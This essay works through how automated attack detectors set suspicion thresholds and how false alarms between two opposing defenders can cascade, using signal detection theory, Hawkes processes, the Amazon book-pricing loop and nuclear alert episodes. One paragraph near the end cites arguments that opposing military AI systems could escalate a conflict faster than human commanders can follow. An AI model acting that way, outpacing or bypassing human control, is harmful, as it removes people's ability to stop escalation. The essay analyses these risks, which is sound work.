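# Setting suspicion thresholds when opposing automated defenders watch each other

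## What is a suspicion threshold, and how should a single defender set one?

An automated defender is a system that watches for attacks and reacts to them without waiting for a person to decide. Programs that guard computer networks work this way, and so do parts of some air and missile defences. Sensors provide only evidence of an attack, which may be strong or weak, so the defender needs a rule for how much is enough. Its suspicion threshold is the level of evidence at which it starts to treat what it detects as an attack. Once the evidence passes that level, the defender raises an alarm and goes on alert, which means it enters a protective state, such as dispersing aircraft from their bases or blocking incoming traffic.

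Setting a threshold is harder when two opponents, A and B, each run such a system. Each has sensors pointed at the other, a threshold, and an automatic reaction that the other side's sensors can detect. If A goes on alert by mistake, B's sensors register aircraft moving or connections closing, which may look much like preparation for an attack, and B may go on alert in turn. A useful baseline for comparison is the threshold A should set if B never reacted, which can be worked out with signal detection theory. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, the mathematics was in place by 1954, and psychologists, doctors and weather forecasters have used it since.

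### Hits, misses and false alarms

Defender A must decide whether to raise an alarm on each of many separate occasions, such as each sweep of a radar or each batch of entries in a computer's log. An alarm during an attack is a hit, and silence during an attack is a miss. An alarm when there is no attack is a false alarm. Doctors and statisticians call a false alarm a "false positive" and a miss a "false negative". The fourth outcome, silence when there is no attack, is usually by far the most common.

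Two rates describe how well A does. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of quiet occasions that raise one. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is often very different. In the example worked out below, the false alarm rate is about 1%, but about 94% of the alarms are false.

Mistakes happen because readings are sometimes alarming when there is no attack and mild when there is one. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure inside the eye. In its example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. An eye with a reading of 5 must therefore be healthy, and one with a reading of 45 must be diseased. A reading between 10 and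 40 could come from either, so a doctor who has to say yes or no must pick a cut-off somewhere in that range and accept errors on both sides of it.

Better data shrink the overlap but seldom eliminate it. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, points out that however accurately an algorithm scores airline passengers, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap. Somebody therefore has to choose the score at which extra screening begins.

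Lowering the threshold on a given detector produces more hits but also more false alarms. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer screening. If a radiologist orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, that might pick up 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those numbers to 95 and 50. Whether the 15 extra cancers found justify the 30 extra false alarms depends not just on the detector but on how bad each kind of error is and what proportion of the women have cancer.

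### The ROC curve and d′

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so strict that nothing raises an alarm, and climbs to the top right, where everything does. A detector that guesses at random gives the straight diagonal between those corners. Better detectors give curves that bow towards the top left, where a detector would catch every attack and raise no false alarms.

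The area under the curve is a common measure of a detector's quality. It runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Another measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime" and also called sensitivity), suits cases in which quiet readings and attack readings both follow normal distributions with the same spread. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the two distributions coincide. A d′ of 3, the value in the example below, corresponds to an area of about 0.98, which is very good. For comparison, Swets and colleagues report an area of 0.97 for the better blood tests for HIV and 0.82 for a statistical rule that predicts which psychiatric patients will commit violence after discharge.

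Moving the threshold takes A to another point on the same curve, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Improving the sensors raises the whole curve, so A can reduce both kinds of error at once.

American tornado warnings seem to show both a better detector and, later, a stricter threshold. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, followed the warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes for which forecasters gave advance warning rose from about a quarter to about two thirds by the early 2000s, while the share of warnings that proved false slowly fell. The detector (radar, software and forecasters together) was getting better. In 2012 the share of false warnings fell again, but advance warnings fell too, from 70% of tornadoes in 2011 to around 50% from 2013 to 2016. Brooks and Correia infer that the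 Weather Service had begun to put more weight on avoiding false alarms, which amounts to a stricter threshold. The default duration of a warning also shrank in 2012, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop.

### The rule for the best threshold

The best point for A on its curve depends on two facts from outside the detector: how often attacks happen and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the base rate, the share of occasions on which an attack is under way, and suppose the sensors return a reading x.

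Quiet occasions make up 1 − p of the total. Write q(x) for how often a quiet occasion produces the reading x (strictly, the height of the quiet distribution at that point). If A raises an alarm at x, these are the occasions on which it pays for a false alarm. Attacks make up p of the total, and a(x) is how often an attack produces the same reading. If A stays silent at x, these are the occasions on which it pays for a miss. Over the long run, raising the alarm is cheaper when

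p × a(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × q(x) × cost of a false alarm

and dividing through gives

a(x) / q(x) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often attacks produce this reading than quiet occasions do. The right side does not depend on the reading, so A's designers can calculate it once in advance and have the system act whenever the likelihood ratio is larger. The likelihood ratio at the threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at the corresponding point. When attacks are rare or false alarms are very harmful, the best point is therefore on the steep part of the curve near the bottom left, with few false alarms and a lower hit rate. The best point is further up and to the right when attacks are common or misses are very harmful.

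The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) reaches the same rule differently, by finding the threshold that minimizes the total expected burden of both errors. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals. That formula has four terms instead of two because it counts the benefits of correct decisions as well as the costs of wrong ones. The two-term version is equivalent if the cost of a false alarm is how much worse off A is for raising an alarm on a quiet occasion instead of staying silent, and the cost of a miss is how much worse off A is for staying silent during an attack instead of raising an alarm.

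Under that second definition, a miss is harmful only to the extent that the alarm would have helped. If an attack would destroy A's aircraft whether or not they had scattered, the miss adds little harm even though the attack is a catastrophe, and the rule gives no reason for a hair-trigger threshold.

### A worked case

Suppose A's quiet readings average 0 and its attack readings average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 3. An attack is under way on one occasion in a thousand (p = 0.001), and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. These invented numbers favor the defender, because the sensors are excellent and one in a thousand is a high rate of attack for most systems.

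The right side of the rule is (0.999 / 0.001) × (1 / 100), or 9.99, so Defender A should raise an alarm when a reading is at least about ten times as likely under attack as in quiet. For these two normal distributions, the likelihood ratio at a reading x is e^(3x − 4.5). Setting 3x − 4.5 equal to the natural logarithm of 9.99 (about 2.30) gives a threshold of x ≈ 2.27.

Just under 1.2% of quiet readings and about 77% of attack readings lie above 2.27. In a million occasions there are 1,000 attacks, of which A catches 768 and misses 232. The other 999,000 occasions are quiet and produce about 11,700 false alarms. Real attacks therefore account for only about 6% of the alarms, even with the best threshold for these sensors and costs. The table compares this threshold with some others, per million occasions, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

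| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% | 67 | 66,700 | 1.4% | 73,400 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 2.3% | 159 | 22,700 | 3.6% | 38,600 |
| 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 232 | 11,700 | 6.2% | 34,900 |
| 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 309 | 6,200 | 10% | 37,100 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 1,350 | 27% | 51,300 |

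A threshold of 1.5 is halfway between the two averages, and a quiet occasion and an attack are equally likely to produce a reading at that point. This threshold costs more than twice as much as the best one. Switching the detector off would cost 100,000.

A's total cost also changes little near its minimum. For any threshold between 2.0 and 2.5, it is at most about a tenth above the minimum, which helps a designer who has only a rough idea of p. But the number of false alarms varies almost fourfold across that range, so thresholds that are nearly equally good for A produce very different numbers of alerts for an opponent to look at.

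Only the product of the two ratios matters in the formula, so cutting the base rate to a tenth has almost the same effect as making a miss a tenth as harmful. In this example, either change raises the best threshold by about 0.77. Even with the same required likelihood ratio, the error rates depend on the quality of the sensors. The National Research Council gives a medical example in which 1% of people have a disease, early detection gains a patient half a year of life, and a false positive takes a twentieth of a year from a healthy person's life. The required likelihood ratio is 9.9, almost the same as A's. Yet the best cut-off catches only 42% of the sick, with a 1% false positive rate, because the council's distributions for sick and healthy people overlap more than A's two distributions do. If 10% of people have the disease, the required ratio falls to 0.90, and the best cut-off catches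 80% of the sick, with a 17% false positive rate.

### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The one-in-sixteen figure surprises people who look only at the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Psychologists and statisticians call their mistake the base-rate fallacy, which is judging what an alarm means without considering how common the threat is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the few people who are sick.

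Axelsson then applies the argument to intrusion detection systems, which search computer network activity for signs of a break-in. He imagines a small installation of a few tens of workstations that generates a million log records a day. There are perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in a million are hostile, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every hostile record and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. With a more realistic hit rate of 70% and the same false alarm rate, about 42% would be false.

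In Axelsson's calculation, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand means that only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Cutting the hit rate from 100% to 70% does rather little harm, while a hundredfold increase in the false alarm rate makes a useful detector useless. Axelsson concludes that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect rather than with the vast number of harmless records.

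How close did real detectors come? Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests. Several systems had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which would leave somewhere between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand pointing at a real intrusion. A few came near the target, among them the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though the test traffic there was simulated and Axelsson doubted that the result would carry over to live networks. The base rate itself was his own estimate, as he admits. A site under heavier attack would do better. But he also saw no reason for things to improve with time, since faster computers write more log records and intrusions are unlikely to grow as quickly. Two decades later Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy was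 still in effect, and that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. (What real security centres do with their alarms is a matter for the discussion of computer networks further on.)

The more harmless activity a defender watches, the more false alarms it raises for each real attack it catches. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a device that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for finding plastic explosives in luggage. The device would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. In ordinary service, it would have raised five million false alarms for every real one, which implies roughly one bomb in every 95 million bags.

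A threshold that suits one base rate can be badly wrong for another, even with the same sensor. According to Swets and colleagues, makers of HIV tests set their thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when clinics began testing people. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to about 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the likelihood ratio that should trigger a positive result falls from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the methadone clinic visitors. A military defender has a comparable problem when a crisis begins, because the chance of an attack may be many times higher than it was a month earlier.

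### How many false alarms are worth it

A defender can still have a well-set threshold when most of its alarms are false. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes this case from evolutionary medicine. Suppose an animal hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an animal that fails to run when there is a lion loses the equivalent of 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse argues that panic, pain and vomiting often look excessive because evolution has tuned them in the same way. Each response does far less harm than the disaster it occasionally prevents.

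The same logic applies to A's threshold of 2.27 in the worked case. A reading exactly at the threshold has about a 1% chance of being an attack, which is the break-even point when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Nesse adds that 99% of responses will then be false alarms, but this is true only for noises right at the threshold, since louder noises are more likely to be lions. Across all readings above the threshold, 94% of A's alarms are false. A defender that insisted on being right most of the time would let through far too many attacks.

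The argument is weakest where it assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. Nesse's animal uses 100 calories on each one, whether it is the first or the thousandth. That assumption is doubtful when people have to respond to the alarms. Drawing on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, Axelsson thought that most operators would lose all faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. He also mentions old security lore that a burglar should strike during a building's normal working hours, because the staff have grown used to false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe a similar worry about aircraft cockpits, where officials had asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one warning in twenty was true. Defender A's rate of one true alarm in sixteen is only slightly better.

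*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that when the share of false tornado warnings in an area rises by one standard deviation, expected deaths rise by between 12% and 29%. It also found that the harm from false alarms roughly matched the benefit of longer warning, so the Weather Service could not save lives simply by trading one for the other. A fully automated defender avoids part of this problem because software doesn't start ignoring alarms after too many false ones. But every alert still uses fuel, loses business or blocks traffic, and there is no longer a person who might ignore a false one.

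Waiting for more evidence can also reduce the losses from misses and false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time" policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is too costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless. The gain can be large. If A could take a second, independent reading on each occasion, its d′ would rise from 3 to about 4.2. At the new best threshold, the hit rate would be 94%, the false alarm rate 0.4%, and one alarm in five would be real. But the second reading takes time, which a defender against missiles may not have. And if the same glitch can distort both readings, they are not independent and the gain shrinks.

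Many organisations never set a threshold deliberately. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians look for cracks in them, with 121 technicians using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Some of this variation came from differences in skill between bases, but much of it came from technicians setting their thresholds arbitrarily. Each technician acted as if a missed crack were some particular number of times as bad as a needlessly grounded aircraft, whether or not they had ever thought about it. Buyers of cockpit warning systems made a similar implicit judgement when their contracts specified a high hit rate but no false alarm rate.

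### The assumption behind the formula

All of these calculations assume that A's alarms do not change what A will see. Swets and colleagues state part of this assumption when they say that the formula uses the probabilities of the two conditions "independent of the decision process". The assumption is safe for most of their examples. A technician's report does not make a crack in a wing grow, and a tornado warning does not affect the storm.

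An armed opponent with its own sensors notices A's alerts. If an alert leads B to disperse forces or close connections, A's sensors will pick up more activity even though B does not intend to attack, which shifts the distribution of quiet readings. If the average quiet reading rises from 0 to 1 and A keeps its threshold at 2.27, the false alarm rate rises from 1.2% to about 10%. The base rate of attack may also rise, because B has a reason to strike first if it takes A's alert for preparation to attack. The formula treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but that harm now includes whatever B does in response.

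## How does one false alarm set off others when two defenders react to each other?

Suppose B is a copy of A, with the same sensors and the same threshold of 2.27, and neither side intends to attack. Both thresholds stay fixed here, although real opponents would adjust them in response to each other, a problem that the economist Thomas Schelling modelled. Suppose also that an alert lasts three periods, where a period is the time between readings, and raises the other side's readings by 1.5 throughout. These numbers are invented, like those in the rest of the worked case.

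When noise pushes one of A's readings past 2.27, A raises a false alarm and disperses its aircraft. B's sensors pick up the movement, which raises B's average reading from 0 to 1.5 and its chance of a false alarm in each period from 1.2% to 22%. Over the three periods, B has a 53% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If it does, it disperses its own aircraft, which raises A's readings by 1.5 and gives A the same high chance of a second false alarm.

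Only the first alarm in this chain comes from noise alone. B's sensors correctly detect that A's aircraft are moving, and B's software applies its rule correctly. But B misinterprets the movement, and better sensors would not necessarily prevent that.

### Counting an echo as evidence

When B goes on alert and moves its aircraft, it may be reacting to A's own alert. But A is likely to take the movement as a second piece of evidence that its original suspicious reading was right.

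If A treats B's reaction as independent evidence, it can overestimate the danger more than tenfold. Suppose A's reading is exactly at the threshold, which means about a 1% chance of attack, and B goes on alert shortly before 80% of its real attacks. If A had done nothing, a peaceful B would have had only a 3.5% chance of going on alert by mistake within three periods. An alert at B would then be about 23 times as likely before an attack as in quiet, and seeing one would raise A's estimate from 1% to about 19%. But A's own alert raises a peaceful B's chance of going on alert to 53%, so the correct ratio is about 1.5 and the correct estimate is about 1.5%.

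An automated detector can make the same mistake as an analyst who misjudges B's motives. A's formula for the likelihood ratio, e^(3x − 4.5), is based on quiet readings averaging 0. Adding 1.5 to the reading x multiplies the ratio by e^4.5, or about 90, whatever the reason for the increase.

Engineers who combine reports from many sensors call this kind of double counting "data incest". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives an example with two restaurant customers. The first posts a poor rating. The second reads it and, partly because of it, posts a poor rating too. The first customer returns to the site, sees that somebody else also disliked the restaurant, and posts another poor rating with more confidence. Both customers are honest, but their ratings count one bad meal at least twice.

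Hamdi and Krishnamurthy also give a method for removing the error, but it works only for some patterns of communication, and only when the network's administrator knows who saw whose rating and when. Two armed opponents have no such administrator. A knows when it went on alert, but it may not know whether B moved its aircraft because it noticed the alert or for some other reason.

*Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) provides some experimental evidence on how easily this pattern arises. Pairs drawn from 36 students judged which of two grids of circles had the larger average diameter. Each student saw the partner's latest answer before answering again, and a trial ended when both had stopped changing their answers. In 79% of 1,658 trials, one student's answer could have influenced the partner and then come back to the first student as apparent support. In 21% of trials,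 this happened and at least one student also changed an answer. The students did not record what they had privately seen, so the experiment cannot establish that double counting caused the changes, and its design made the pattern likely. The pairs reached agreement in 66% of trials but both settled on the correct answer in only 32%, so about half of the agreements were wrong.

### How many alerts one alert becomes

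Two numbers are enough for a first estimate of how far a chain of false alarms will run. Let a be B's response rate to A, meaning the average number of extra alerts that one alert at A causes at B. Let b be A's response rate to B, defined the same way. The rates count only extra alerts because some false alarms would have happened anyway.

One alert at A causes a alerts at B on average. Each of those causes b alerts at A, which makes ab, and these cause a × ab further alerts at B. Adding up the whole chain, including the first alert, gives

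1 + a + ab + a(ab) + (ab)² + … = (1 + a) × [1 + ab + (ab)² + …] = (1 + a) / (1 − ab).

The product ab is the loop gain, the average number of new alerts at A that one alert at A causes in one round trip through B. If the loop gain is below 1, the rounds shrink on average and their sum is finite, but if it is above 1, they grow on average and the sum has no limit.

When the two sides are alike, a and b both equal some rate g, the loop gain is g², and the total simplifies to 1 / (1 − g). A response rate of 0.5 therefore doubles the number of alerts, and a rate of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The total rises steeply as g approaches 1, so a small change in g matters much more when g is already high.

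In the worked case, an alert at A raises B's false alarm rate by about 21 percentage points for three periods, so it causes an average of g = 3 × 0.21 ≈ 0.63 extra false alarms at B. Each false alarm that the other side did not provoke leads to a total of about 2.7 false alarms across the two sides, including the first. Chains die out because the loop gain, about 0.4, is below 1.

Moving both sides' thresholds by half a standard deviation in either direction makes a large difference, as the first and last rows of this table show.

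| Threshold on both sides | Hit rate | Spontaneous false alarms per side, per million occasions | Response rate g | False alarms per spontaneous one, by the formula | The same, with overlaps counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | 89% | 38,300 | 1.07 | no limit | 4.6 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 22,700 | 0.86 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 69% | 6,200 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
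| 2.77 | 59% | 2,800 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Raising both thresholds to 2.77 cuts g to 0.30, so each spontaneous false alarm leads to a total of 1.4 false alarms, including itself. It also makes spontaneous false alarms rarer. But the hit rate falls from 77% to 59%, so each side would miss about 18 more of every 100 real attacks.

Lowering both thresholds to 1.77 raises g to 1.07, so each alert causes, on average, more than one alert on the other side, and the alerts sustain each other. The change looks fairly harmless if one counts only spontaneous false alarms, which rise a little more than threefold. The crossing point, where g equals 1, is a threshold of about 1.84. A designer who tested either system alone would see nothing unusual at that threshold.

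When two defenders react to each other, the number of false alarms differs about sevenfold between thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5, even after the correction for overlaps in the last column. For a lone defender, the difference is almost fourfold.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula counts every alert separately, even when alerts overlap. If A raises alarms in two successive periods, its aircraft stay dispersed and B's readings stay raised for four periods, but the formula counts six. The last column corrects for this by following both sides period by period and restarting the three-period alert at each new alarm. The correction makes almost no difference at a threshold of 2.77, where alerts are rare and seldom overlap, but it halves the result at 2.0.

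Overlaps also explain why a response rate g above 1 cannot produce infinitely many alarms, since neither side can be on alert more than 100% of the time. At 1.77, each side spends about 39% of its time on alert, compared with 11% if the other side never reacted, and at least one side is on alert just over half the time. Because g is only slightly above 1 here, both sides still happen to be quiet at the same time now and then. A higher g would make such breaks rarer. When g is above 1, one piece of noise can therefore start a lasting alert that needs no further noise to keep going.

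The model also gives every alert the same strength, but a defender might react more strongly to the fifth alert in a week than to the first, or less strongly. It also assumes that an alert affects only the opponent. If going on alert makes A search harder with its own sensors, A's alert can lead directly to more alarms at A. With a self-response rate s on both sides, the total becomes 1 / (1 − s − g), and chains stop dying out once s + g reaches 1.

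### Branching and Hawkes processes

The same arithmetic describes any process in which events cause more events of a similar kind, which mathematicians call a branching process. The standard example is a family tree in which each person has a random number of children. If the average is below one, the family eventually dies out.

A Hawkes process adds timing. It is a model of events in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while, and Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, trace it to work that Alan Hawkes published in 1971. Seismologists took it up for aftershocks, and it later spread to finance. Laub and colleagues also list retaliatory attacks between gangs among the things it can describe, which is perhaps the closest of their examples to two armed defenders. In its mutually exciting form, with one stream of events for each side,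 A's alarm rate is

A's rate at time t = A's spontaneous rate + the sum, over B's earlier alarms, of φ(time since that alarm)

where φ describes how strongly an alarm at B still affects A after a given time. The total area under φ is the response rate. In the worked case φ is a flat block, 0.21 high and three periods long, with an area of 0.63. A real φ would more likely fade, as aircraft return to base one by one.

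For a single stream, Laub and colleagues give the expected size of the k-th generation of triggered events as the k-th power of the branching ratio g, the average number of events that one event directly triggers. Summing the generations gives the same 1 / (1 − g) as before, and the long-run rate of events is the spontaneous rate divided by 1 − g. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) points out that the branching ratio is also the fraction of all events that earlier events triggered. At a threshold of 2.27, about 63% of the false alarms on both sides are therefore reactions to other false alarms. An officer at B who investigated each of B's false alarms would usually trace it to something A had really done.

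The average of 2.7 events does not describe a typical chain well. Under the Hawkes model, the number of events in a chain follows a Borel distribution, as *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022) sets out. With g = 0.63, 53% of spontaneous false alarms set off no reaction, while about 4% grow into chains of ten or more events. Two defenders could therefore go through many isolated false alarms, conclude that the other side does not react much, and then run into a long chain even though nothing about the system has changed.

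When the loop gain g is above 1, the expected number of alerts in a chain is infinite, but a chain may still stop early because its first few alerts happen to provoke no others. With g = 1.07, only about one spontaneous alarm in eight would start a chain that never ends, if overlaps are ignored. A few quiet years are therefore weak evidence that g is below 1.

In a Poisson process, the usual model for rare accidents, one event does not change the chance of the next, so the model cannot represent one alarm setting off another. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used Poisson processes, along with diagrams of how failures combine, to study how the United States or Russia might misinterpret a false alarm and start a nuclear war. Poisson processes suit faults such as a broken chip, because a fault in one country is unlikely to cause a fault in the other. If alerts do provoke alerts, the alarms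 will come in clusters, and a plain Poisson model fitted to the average rate will underestimate the chance of several alarms in quick succession.

### When one side reacts more than the other

Real opponents are seldom identical. Suppose B reacts strongly to A (a = 4), while A hardly reacts to B (b = 0.1). The loop gain is 0.4, the same as in the symmetric case at 2.27, but one false alarm at A now leads to 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3 alerts, instead of 2.7. One false alarm at B leads to only 1.1 / 0.6, or about 1.8 alerts.

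The loop gain determines whether chains die out, but it is a poor guide to how large they get first. *Non-normal amplification in multitype Hawkes-ETAS models of earthquake triggering* (Sornette, 2026) replaces the single branching ratio that seismologists usually use to summarize aftershocks with a table of the rates at which three kinds of fault movement trigger one another. The system is stable if the table's largest eigenvalue is below 1, which for two defenders without self-response is the same as a loop gain below 1. In the paper's numerical examples, making the rates unequal produces much larger cascades without changing the eigenvalues. The applications to real earthquake regions are tentative, but the mathematics holds for any set of events that trigger each other.

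Sornette also warns that fitting a single branching ratio to such a system may overestimate the ratio. In the lopsided example, an observer who saw only chains that began at A, averaging 8.3 alerts, would infer a symmetric response rate of 0.88 and wrongly conclude that the pair was close to a runaway chain of alerts. The remedy would also differ from the symmetric case, because most of the extra alerts come from B's first reaction, and lowering A's already small response rate would achieve little.

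More defenders make chains harder to stop. If three identical defenders all watch one another, each alert reaches two others, and chains die out only if 2g < 1. At a threshold of 2.27, two defenders are safely below the limit, but three are above it, with 2g ≈ 1.26. This matters for nuclear weapons because many countries are involved. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) counts at least eighteen that take part in nuclear command and control or closely related work. Sensors and networks increasingly link their national systems. Bracken thinks the joint behaviour of those systems is still unknown, and the formula cannot supply the missing response rates.

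### The 23-million-dollar book about flies

Two pricing programs on Amazon formed a loop with a gain above 1. In 2011, a researcher in the lab of Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were priced at over $1.7 million each.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen worked out two sellers' pricing rules by watching the book's page for days. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. They peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because somebody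 had noticed. At 27% a day, a price of $134.97 would take about 51 days to reach the peak.

Each pricing rule made sense on its own. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy and meant to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a margin over the other seller's price. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have settled on a price at once. Against bordeebook's multiplier, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to stop the climb, and it could not have learned this from its own sales.

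This loop is cleaner than anything two militaries are likely to produce. Prices are exact and public, the sellers' reactions involved no chance, and a price has no upper limit, whereas a defender can only be on alert or not. The loop also needed no noise to keep running. As with A and B, the product of the two reactions decided the outcome, and neither program had a check for an absurd result. The programs changed their prices only once a day, yet the prices rose well past a million dollars before anyone intervened. In the 2010 stock market crash, programs reacted to each other far faster.

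### What makes coupling strong or weak

Coupling depends first on ambiguity, or how much a defensive alert looks like preparation for an attack. Dispersing bombers protects them from a first strike but also puts them in the air, as an attack would. A government might fill its shelters purely for protection, or because it expects retaliation for an attack it is about to launch. In the worked case, an alert raises the other side's readings by 1.5, and much of that shift comes from ambiguity. At a threshold of 2.27, a shift of 1.0 would give a g of 0.27, while a shift of 2.0 would give a g of 1.15, and the alerts would sustain each other.

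The response rate also depends on how much of A's activity B can detect. An alert that B cannot detect has no effect on B, however threatening it would look. A better sensor therefore lowers the response rate if it separates attacks from alerts more clearly, but raises it if it merely detects more of A's movements. Bracken worried about the second kind of sensor in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay from the late 1980s. He argued that American and Soviet warning systems had become so good at detecting each other's activity that the two nuclear forces had in effect combined into one system, in which each side might believe it was taking a precaution while the other saw a threat.

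His example from April 1978 is a useful test of the model because the chain of reactions stopped. Two Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed aircraft to other bases, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected the response almost immediately. The submarines soon withdrew to their usual positions.

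Here the coupling was strong because one side's alert quickly changed what the other side did, but the response made the first side's readings less alarming. This episode fits the standard Hawkes process less well than a version described by Laub and colleagues, in which events make further events less likely. Bracken thought the same bomber movement during a crisis might have suggested preparations to launch. In quiet times, each side could see that the rest of the other's forces were inactive. In a crisis, many units move at once, headquarters receive far more reports, and some of the usual checks are gone. A response rate measured in peacetime may therefore be much too low for a crisis.

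At a threshold of 2.27, each period of alert adds about 0.21 to g, so an alert that lasts one period gives g = 0.21 and one that lasts five gives 1.05. A defender that stays on alert a little longer as a precaution can therefore push the pair past the limit, even if neither threshold changes. Long alerts also keep the other side's readings high while it checks whether its own alarm was false.

If both sides react twice as fast but each alert still causes the same number of responses, g and the expected size of a chain stay the same, and the chain unfolds in half the time. But speed makes it less likely that a person will break the chain. Suppose officers on both sides, given enough time, would cancel half of the alerts that their systems start in reaction to the other side. At a threshold of 1.77, this would cut g from 1.07 to 0.53, and a lasting alert would become a chain of about two alarms.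 If the systems react before the officers can check anything, g stays at 1.07.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that military AI systems on opposing sides could react to each other in fractions of a second and set off an escalation that neither side's commanders could follow, even with people formally in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that escalation could come from automated systems and people responding to one another under pressure and with incomplete information, without an AI deciding to start a conflict. Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither includes an estimate of a response rate. Under the formula, escalation also depends on how often the systems' alerts provoke each other. Fast systems whose alerts rarely do so will produce short chains quickly, while slow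 ones with a loop gain above 1 can still keep each other on alert for weeks.

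## What happens when each side adjusts its threshold to the other's?

Once the designers on each side learn that the other side's system can make mistakes, they will adjust their own defender's threshold. Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The paper, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, starts with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

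### Why fear alone does not multiply

One might expect such fears to build on each other without limit. Schelling's first model shows that among rational players they don't. He gives both sides these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so two sides that understood each other would hold back. Schelling then adds a chance for each side, known to both, that it attacks even though it should not, because its leaders are irrational, they secretly prefer war, or somebody launches by accident.

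If each side has a 20% chance of attacking despite deciding to hold back, a joint decision to hold back is worth 0.64 to each, because there is a 64% chance that neither attacks, and the gains and losses from one-sided attacks cancel out. Attacking an opponent that has decided to hold back is worth only 0.4, so both sides hold back and the danger stays at the original 20% each. If each chance is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack and get nothing. If only B's chance is 80%, A attacks in self-defence, and B attacks because it knows A will.

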